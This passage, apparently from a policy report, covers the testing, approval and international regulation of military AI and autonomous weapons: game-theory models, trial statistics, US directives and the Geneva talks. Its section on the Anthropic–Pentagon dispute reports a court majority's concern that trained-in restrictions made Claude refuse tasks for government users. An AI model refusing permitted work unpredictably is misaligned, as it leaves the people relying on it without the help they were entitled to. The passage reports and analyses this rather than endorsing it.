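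Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on whether states kept it. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, but they have kept to some informal arrangements, such as the Australia Group, which limits exports that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. The content of a pledge seems to matter more. Any system can meet a pledge to use AI "responsibly", but a pledge to publish how many hours a weapon was tested would expose an army that had skipped the tests.

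Weak rules can also delay stronger ones. In 1980 states agreed to keep landmines away from civilians, mainly by marking minefields, but many states ignored the rule. Its failure helped lead to a full ban 17 years later.

Horowitz and Kahn have a different worry, that the talks increasingly fail to reflect what armies do. In February 2026 only 35 countries endorsed the final document of a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Armies in several wars are already using the technology while diplomats discuss restrictions. These armies follow differing national policies and have little chance to learn from one another's mistakes.

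In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) argued that fears about machines destroying humanity had distracted people from ordinary risks in testing, training and operations. He compared this to safety policy at the oil company BP, whose chief executive made staff put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before the company's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

These criticisms concern the content of the talks more than their timing. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, to keep developing practical rules without waiting for the great powers. The summit did aim at practical measures, according to Just Security's *Artificial Urgency*. But an agreement among middle powers can't reassure the United States and China about each other.

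### Cheating and a two-state game

A state that tests carefully while its rival secretly rushes could lose a war. The Conversation reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both do better if both keep it than if both break it. States do cheat on arms agreements; the Soviet Union, for example, was expanding its biological weapons programme even as it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

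Whether testing is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a state suffers from its own accidents. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose two states each choose to test their weapons fully or rush them into service. Leaving accidents aside, each gets 3 if both test and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Rushing is then better whatever the other state does, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the other tests and 2 rather than 0 if the other rushes.

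Now subtract 1.5 from any state that rushes, to represent fratricide and other accidents. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| A rushes | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A does better by testing if B tests (3 versus 2.5), and by rushing if B rushes (0.5 versus 0). Both states prefer that both test, but each will test only if it is confident that the other will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

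Researchers have used both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to describe AI races. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, presents a scenario about limiting autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma but links the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that some scholars now describe the race towards superintelligence as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

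Suppose A thinks B will test with probability p. A's expected payoff is 3p from testing and 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or 2p + 0.5, from rushing, so testing is better if p is above 0.5. This assumes an accident loss of 1.5. If the loss is L, testing is better when p is above 2 − L.

| Accident loss for a state that rushes | How likely the rival must be to test |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Rushing is better even if the rival is certain to test |
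| 1.2 | More than 80% |
| 1.5 | More than 50% |
| 1.8 | More than 20% |
| 2.2 | Testing is better even if the rival is certain to rush |

In the middle three rows, assurance that the other state will test can change a state's best choice without any threat of punishment. For example, if the loss is 1.5 and A thinks B is 40 percent likely to test, A rushes. If B then invites observers to its trials and A's estimate rises to 60 percent, A tests.

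The game stops being an assurance game when states expect too small a loss from accidents. A government that has never tested a weapon properly may underestimate the weapon's faults, and it may ignore harm to foreigners. If half of the expected loss of 1.5 falls on other countries' civilians, a state that ignores that half counts a loss of only 0.75, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

War has a similar effect, because it makes an advantage more valuable. If getting ahead is worth 5 instead of 4, rushing against a rival that tests brings 3.5, more than the 3 from testing.

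Shared harm makes assurance harder in another way. Suppose that if either state rushes, an accident lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5. A state that tests while its rival rushes now gets −1.5, so it must be more than 80 percent sure that the rival will test too before testing is worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an extreme version of this result in a model of the race to build human-level AI, where the size of the shared catastrophe has no effect on whether a competitor waits.

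The more rivals a state has, the less confident it can be that all of them will test their systems. If it has seven rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to test, the chance that all seven will is only 48 percent.

Mistaken fears can be enough to start an arms race. Early in the First World War, Germany knew that France had experimented with gas grenades, and American newspapers reported that the French had an artillery shell that released poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth think these false reports may have helped push Germany into developing its own gas weapons.

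### What became of earlier rules

States have tried to restrict weapons before anyone used them, during wars and after decades of harm.

| Rule | When states agreed on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No gas projectiles, bombs from balloons or expanding bullets (1899) | While the weapons were new | Only the rule on expanding bullets held |
| Warn merchant ships and protect their crews before sinking them (1907, restated until 1936) | Before and between the world wars | Submarines broke it in both wars |
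| Keep landmines away from civilians (1980) | After wide use | Many states ignored it |
| No lasers designed to blind people permanently (1995) | Before use in war | No known use in war |
| No antipersonnel landmines (1997) | After mass harm | 162 members, but five recent withdrawals |

Advocates of early standards favour the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent. The ICRC held expert meetings on these weapons from 1989 to 1991 and later warned that such a laser would cost no more than a rifle and soon reach terrorists and criminals. Participants at one meeting concluded that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 to 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

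States also gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. The United States had already invested in these weapons, but it accepted a ban as long as it could keep lasers for aiming, measuring distance and countering optical devices. Lasers that temporarily dazzle people also stayed legal.

*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) lists 12 conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Crootof finds that autonomous weapons clearly meet only one of them, an active campaign by civil society. The weapons are unusually effective, armed forces already use them, and violations of a ban would be hard to detect. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban is more necessary because the weapons are so revolutionary, but that doesn't make states more willing to accept one. Crootof thinks states may still regulate autonomous weapons even if they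 won't ban them.

The submarine rules existed before either world war but still failed. They required a warship to warn a merchant ship and provide for the safety of its crew before sinking it, which was difficult for a submarine because it relied on stealth and had no room for extra people. German submarines mostly followed the rules at first. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so a submarine that surfaced to give a warning might come under fire. By January 1917, Germany had declared that it would sink ships around Britain without warning.

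States restated the rules in 1922, 1930 and 1936 without solving this problem. Germany ordered its submarines to obey them when war with Britain began in September 1939, then loosened the order within weeks. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A rule that a person must approve every attack could fail in the same way. Armies want autonomous drones partly because jamming cuts the link to the operator, and a drone that must wait for approval is useless once the link is gone. Governments might accept such a rule in peacetime and abandon it early in a war. They could more easily keep a rule requiring tests before fielding, or one requiring a timer that ends a munition's search after an hour, because the weapon would remain useful when the link is jammed.

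An accident can also destroy a limit that both sides want to keep. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany each avoided deliberately bombing the other's cities. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon gave up their restraint.

Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, even after they began bombing each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth explain that "no gas" was a clear line that both sides could recognise, whereas limits on bombing were a matter of degree, and stray bombs could cross them. They also credit fear of retaliation and the belief that gas would not change the outcome of the war. A limit on autonomous weapons would be as fragile as the limits on bombing if a single malfunction could look like a deliberate violation,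 unless the states had a trusted way to explain accidents to each other.

States agreed to ban landmines after stockpiling them for decades, which is evidence against the strongest version of the reliance argument. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. In 1997, 122 states signed the ban, and states have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many governments thought they were giving up something they no longer used.

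Some members of the Mine Ban Treaty changed their minds about it once they faced danger again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, and that Ukraine, which is still bound by it, has produced and used new mines. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025.

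The timing of a rule therefore predicts little by itself. States agreed on all three 1899 rules early, but two failed, while the late ban on landmines partly succeeded. Scharre and Lamberth find that restraint lasts when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, the rule draws a clear line, militaries can obey it in combat, each side can see what the other is doing, and few states need to agree. They drew these conditions from the same cases they use them to explain, so the conditions are less reliable for predicting new cases. Still, the submarine rules show that setting a rule early won't make it work if militaries can't follow it.

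### What states can still shape early

In November 2026, states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A text agreed in 2028 might still be early for some systems but not for others.

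| System | Use at the end of 2026 | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defences and radar-hunting munitions | In service for decades | Improve testing and training |
| Drones with last-mile guidance | Common in Ukraine | Little while the war lasts |
| Munitions that find their own targets | Some reported use by Russia and Ukraine | Limit targets, area and search time before most armies buy them |
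| Autonomous weapons that target people | No public evidence of routine use | Ban them or set strict limits |
| Targeting software | Large-scale US use, reported Israeli use | Require better checks through software updates |
| Armed drone boats | First attacks | Agree on how they behave near other ships |

It is too late to set standards early for the first two groups. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that a common definition of autonomous weapons already covers anti-radiation missiles, some anti-armour weapons and automatic point defences. No government will give these up just because a new standard calls them autonomous. Last-mile guidance makes small drones far more likely to hit their targets, and neither side in Ukraine will probably give it up during the war.

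Drone boats may offer the best opportunity for early standards. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous vessels should act near other ships. Other navies can observe a boat's behaviour without seeing its software, and keeping a safe distance in peacetime requires little sacrifice. A software update could change the behaviour overnight, but other navies might notice the change at the next encounter.

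The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would be fairly clear, and recognition software is least reliable when the lawfulness of an attack depends on a person's conduct. These weapons could have high military value, though, because armies in Ukraine already use piloted drones to hunt individual soldiers. If they find that autonomous versions work well there before 2028, the ban will be much harder to negotiate.

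States have more time to agree on testing standards than on bans, because armies often replace drones and update their software. A state that fielded this year's model without proper tests can still test next year's model properly.

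## Testing and approval within national militaries

Testing begins before anyone has built the weapon. Suppose an army wants a loitering munition that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds, with no link to an operator. People can take eight steps to prevent accidents, from the munition's first design to its use in war.

| Step | What people do | Accidents it can prevent | What it tends to miss |
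|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | List ways the munition could cause unintended harm, then change the design | Known hazards, such as civilians entering the search area after launch | Hazards that nobody thinks of |
| Simulation | Run the software through thousands of artificial missions | Rare combinations of known conditions | Anything the simulator's makers left out |
| Field trials | Fly it against real vehicles, decoys and jamming | Common recognition errors, and parts that fail to work together | Rare failures |
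| Weapons review | Lawyers check whether its use would be lawful | Use in places where it can't tell soldiers from civilians | Fratricide and escalation |
| Senior approval | Officials outside the project examine the evidence | Fielding a weapon on weak evidence because of pressure to hurry | Faults that the file doesn't mention |
| Training | Units practise with it, including when it is wrong | Automation bias and launches in unsuitable conditions | Changes in a later software version |
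| Monitoring | Staff collect data on each attack | Distribution shift and flaws that many units share | Errors by munitions that send nothing back |
| Re-testing | Testers repeat trials after each change | New flaws in an update | Effects outside the repeated trials |

American engineers analyze hazards under MIL-STD-882E. They identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and reduce them. The authority buying the weapon must then accept the risk that remains. British engineers follow Def Stan 00-56, which calls for risks to be made as low as reasonably practicable. Either method might lead engineers to limit the munition's search to ten minutes, so that civilians have less time to enter the area.

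In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) compare these standards with those for self-driving cars. They note that the people who accept a weapon's remaining risk may not be the people it endangers. They also cite a warning about "risk subsidy", in which a good average hides unacceptable behaviour under specific conditions. For example, a munition might make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall but still attack most of the ambulances it encounters in snow.

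Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who conduct this weapons review depend on testers for their facts. If they learn only that a munition finds 95 percent of tanks, they can't judge whether it distinguishes tanks from tractors. They can approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

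### How many trials are enough

A weapon that passes every trial may still fail later. If it fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

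| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 2 days |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

A weapon that is safer than required would often fail the test in the last row. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

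The failure rate a military should accept depends partly on how many attacks it expects to make. If 1 in 100 attacks goes wrong, an army that launches 200 munitions can expect two wrongful attacks. A campaign against 13,000 targets, about the number US forces had struck in Iran by early April 2026, would produce 130 at the same rate and about one at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

These calculations also require trials in which the weapon could make the mistake. Thirty thousand flights over an empty desert provide no evidence about whether a munition will attack a bus. A large total may also include few trials in some conditions. If testers fly 3,000 trials without a failure but only 60 of them in snow, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is 3/60, or 5 percent.

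### Simulation, updates and an adapting enemy

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A million runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in a million, but that bound applies only to the conditions simulated. Suppose one real mission in 200 involves something the simulator lacks, such as smoke from burning tyres, and the munition fails in half of those missions. Its real failure rate is then 1 in 400, and no number of runs in that simulator would reveal it.

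Testers can check a simulator by running the same 300 missions on a computer and on a range. If the results differ, the simulator is wrong, but if they match, testers have some reason to trust it for similar missions. Testers can also use simulation to choose field trials, by finding which combinations of light, speed and angle come closest to causing an error.

Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier trials because those trials tested a different program. Suppose an army updates its munition every month and can fly 300 trials between updates. Trials of the current version alone can't put the upper bound on its failure rate below about 1 percent. Some older evidence remains useful if the update changes one isolated part, such as the battery display. But retraining a recognition model can change all its weights, so testers can't assume it still handles the old cases correctly.

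Estimating a weapon's failure rate from trials assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the trials, but an enemy can deliberately change them. Suppose a munition fails only when a certain striped tarpaulin covers a truck, and such tarpaulins appear in one trial in 10,000. An enemy that learns this may put one on every truck. Having a team try to fool the weapon is a better test for this weakness than thousands of ordinary flights. The test shows how much time, skill and knowledge of the software the team needed, rather than a failure rate.

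Field trials can find common failures at a reasonable cost but can rarely rule out rare ones. A commander can still limit the harm from rare failures by launching fewer munitions at once and restricting where and how long they search.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting.

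The policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the 2012 version, and it remains true of the 2023 text. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department ensures a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the department could change that practice without violating the directive.

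Testing has to be realistic and include enemies who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. The munition in the example can't ask, so it would have to stop by itself. Operators need displays that show clearly what the system is doing, to help avoid confusion like that on the *Vincennes*. Testers must also show that programmers can correct the software quickly. At Dhahran, the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the missile strike.

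The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it leaves the Pentagon's research chief to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Two projects could therefore comply after very different numbers of trials.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check the test evidence, the legal review, the training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use.

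| System | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| Munition that finds and attacks its own targets | Yes, twice |
| Missile that attacks a target an operator has chosen | No |
| Supervised system that defends a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or other objects | No |
| Supervised system that defends a deployed drone or drone boat against objects | No |
| Autonomous jammer that targets only equipment | No |
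| Cyber weapon, mine or targeting software that is not part of a weapon | No, because the directive doesn't cover it |

Weapons in the middle four rows still have to pass realistic tests and a legal review, and commanders may not use them outside the terms of their exemption without senior approval. But the exemption for supervised defences covers systems like the Patriot and Aegis, which were involved in several of the best-documented accidents. A long service record is a reason to exempt such systems from a review meant for novel weapons, but a weaker one when their software or surroundings change.

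An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Officials must compare it with the version they approved rather than the previous one, so a series of small updates should eventually trigger a review, but only if someone tracks the total change. Smaller changes require tests to confirm that safety features still work.

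In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate section on testing, so the duty to test seems to remain even when the review is waived. Outsiders can't tell how often the Pentagon has used the waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

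### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. No updated text had appeared publicly by early December, but the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public text, but it may no longer be in force.

The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and argues that competitors are fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance.

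NSPM-11 also sets requirements that could make weapons safer. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. It calls for standard test methods within 120 days and an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. Its effect on accidents will depend on whether the revised directive keeps the independent review and which "unnecessary barriers" officials remove.

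Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the short deadline. In a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy would have a reason to trick an American weapon into killing people in a country that hosts US forces, because that country might then close its bases or airspace to them. He asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

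The best argument for a revision is that the current definitions no longer fit the technology. Without weakening its tests, the Pentagon could make the two clarifications that Just Security recommends: how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets, and how the definitions apply to AI agents that plan attacks.

### The new targeting doctrine

The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 covers how US forces choose what to attack, including when they use decision-support systems that fall outside the directive. A new chapter on the future suggests that faster warfare and enemy advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to NDTV, the Joint Staff attributed the changes to a multi-year process that drew on exercises and war games, and also pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm.

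The doctrine recognises that relying on AI alone raises moral and legal problems and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law whatever tools they use, which makes them answerable for a wrong strike but gives them no more time or information to prevent one.

The chapter describes possible future systems but does not authorise any of them. It matters in practice because staff write plans, buy equipment and train with doctrine in mind. The Pentagon has not released the document, so outsiders know it only through Bloomberg's account. The latest public version dates from 2018.

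### Fewer independent testers

Much of the work under Directive 3000.09 falls to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The office sets test standards, approves the test plans of major projects and decides what data military units must collect once a weapon is in service. Its independence matters because project managers want their weapons to pass.

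In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut damaging to oversight. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

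The official argument has some force, because the military services also run their own tests and delays in delivering a weapon can lead to deaths. But the office was already overseeing only a small share of fast projects. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a GAO audit of a streamlined route for buying weapons. In February 2026 the office oversaw just 15 of about 110 active projects on that route, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. The other projects may still have had good tests of their own.

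GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers:

- Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations.
- Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

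The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so these answers are not a reliable estimate for the whole department. The division that helps projects apply the guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations, which included dealing with the shortage, but the report found that the department was unlikely to hire more staff.

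A Senate committee has proposed putting the directive's review process into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill would require ways to stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. The database would let units learn from each other's incidents and could eventually provide the failure counts that outside researchers lack. The House version is less specific and gives the Pentagon more discretion.

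Reed, who co-wrote the bill the Senate draft is based on, is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The draft would also give the test office more duties, which it could hardly perform with a third of its budget.

### Faster approvals and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapons review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials should give interim approval to systems whose tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Officials must also treat delay as a risk and put any refusal in a signed document. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently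 unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version followed in November.

Considering the harm delay can cause is reasonable, because a base without working defences may lose people to an attack, as the *Stark* did. Interim approvals can be safer than permanent ones if they expire and require new data. The rule on old test results is riskier. It requires one service to use another's results for the same threat, and forbids repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. If an interceptor passed its tests in the desert, a unit at a snowy airport has to recognise that the change of weather might matter.

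Since September 2026, Pentagon software rules have required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which AI models they used. Human review could catch a faulty line of code, but reviewers cannot find a recognition error by inspecting a model's weights, so field trials remain necessary.

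The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the US military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth wants it to speed up the use of autonomous and robotic systems. Its approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and win the "cost exchange" by spending less on each weapon than the enemy spends to counter it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027.

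A single command could collect failure reports from every service and train crews to a common standard. But a headquarters that Hegseth judges by how fast it fields drones has a reason to treat testing as an obstacle, so its weapons would need testers who don't report to it. The published mission statement doesn't mention safety or testing, though it is only one sentence long and too short to show how the command would work.

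Creating AUTOWARCOM requires legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the annual defence bill was in doubt in early December. The Senate committee had recommended a similar robotics command in June, so the doubts may not reflect opposition to the basic idea. If Congress doesn't act, the organisers expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

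### Britain, NATO and less open militaries

Britain's main rule book, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers more than the US directive. It applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the defence ministry, including decision-support systems, from design to retirement. It would therefore cover a program like Maven, even though a person approves every strike. Teams must assess safety, legal and ethical risks, and the riskiest projects need more senior approval.

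Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a senior officer responsible for applying the policy. These officers described their progress in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Like the United States, Britain requires human involvement that suits the context but does not require a person to approve each attack. It has not published test results for individual weapons, so outsiders can compare the two countries' rules but not how well those rules work.

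NATO does not approve its members' weapons, but it has shared principles for responsible AI and a review board that has worked on a certification standard. It also publishes technical guidance, including AOP-15, which Braun and colleagues describe as a guide to assessing the risks of non-nuclear munitions. Common test methods could help allies trust each other's results, and they matter for preventing fratricide because allied aircraft and air defences operate in the same airspace.

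Membership in the protocol that requires weapons reviews is weak evidence of how carefully a country tests. China and Russia have joined but publish almost nothing about how they carry out their reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the United States requires legal reviews as a matter of policy, and Israel says it conducts them too.

China has published more about its diplomatic position than about how it tests these weapons. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal weapons that combine several features, including having no human involvement throughout the mission and no way to be stopped. A munition with a reliable timer might fall outside that description because the timer could stop it. Wreckage from Russian drones can show which computer a drone carried and what its targets were, but not what tests it passed before launch.

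The most detailed public account of an Israeli acceptance test is the disputed testimony about the check of Lavender's target lists. A random sample of 300 names is enough to estimate a 90 percent success rate to within about 3 or 4 percentage points. If the account is accurate, the main problem was the definition of a correct name and the decision to accept one error in ten, not the sample size.

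### Terms set by suppliers

Companies that make AI models can also restrict how armed forces use them. They can forbid certain uses by contract and train their models to refuse certain requests. A company that hosts the model on its own computers may also be able to cut off access. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far such restrictions can serve as a safeguard.

On 9 January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic kept its limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that the technology for such weapons was not yet reliable enough and that a person should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not limit how commanders use their tools. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded its models from the department's systems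 and from contractors' defence work.

Anthropic challenged this in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled in its favour in a case about broader federal restrictions. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

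Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied partly on evidence that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. He found it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

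The court's majority is worried about a real type of accident. If a model that helps an air-defence crew tell missiles from airliners refuses to answer during an attack, people may die. A restriction known before purchase is much safer than a refusal during a battle, because the military can choose another system or train for the gap. The majority's concern is therefore a stronger argument against unpredictable refusals than against a contract that rules out one use from the start.

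NSPM-11 goes further than the court case. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect crews from a sudden loss of service like the one Ukraine suffered in October. It would also prevent a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw from withdrawing its model without approval. Requiring suppliers to report such flaws immediately, and giving a military office enough staff to act on the reports, would address this problem without letting companies shut systems off themselves.

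A large buyer can also easily avoid a supplier's terms. The Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI on the day it banned Anthropic, and it can build its own models or use ones with public weights. NSPM-11 calls for several suppliers and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company that sets strict terms may therefore lose the work to a competitor without changing how the military fights.

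A supplier may be more useful for what it knows about a model than for its power of veto. It can tell the military which conditions the model has never been exposed to, how often it gives confident wrong answers and what changed in the latest version. If the contract requires the supplier to disclose these weaknesses, testers could focus their limited field trials on them.

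## Negotiating international rules on autonomous weapons

A government can set strict tests for its own weapons but can't make a rival do the same. Most efforts to agree shared rules on autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 the convention's 128 parties agreed for the first time on a description of these weapons and on some principles for using them. They have until 2028 to turn the description and principles into an instrument.

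### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty whose restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can decline the rest. Every five years the parties hold a review conference, which can launch work on a new protocol. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The ban on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force, so a protocol adopted in November 2028 might not take effect until 2031.

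The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody formally objects. If each of 128 governments were 99 percent likely to accept a proposal, and each decided independently, the chance of no objection would be only 28 percent. In practice, governments influence one another. A small state often gives way rather than block a text alone, but a major military power can hold out more easily. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to block progress.

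States that want strict rules can use their veto too. In 2011 about 50 of them blocked a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, because it was weaker than a ban that many of them had already joined. The advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted any protocol that passes. But a state that lets a protocol pass doesn't have to join it.

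The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies in full. The group's next substantial agreement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), was that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations. Later that year the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

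### The description and the prohibitions

The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text", which delegates revised. They finished during the night of Friday 4 September 2026, according to Italy's disarmament delegation (2026). The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The following week, In den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the meeting, he listed a description of the weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies together with related prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility.

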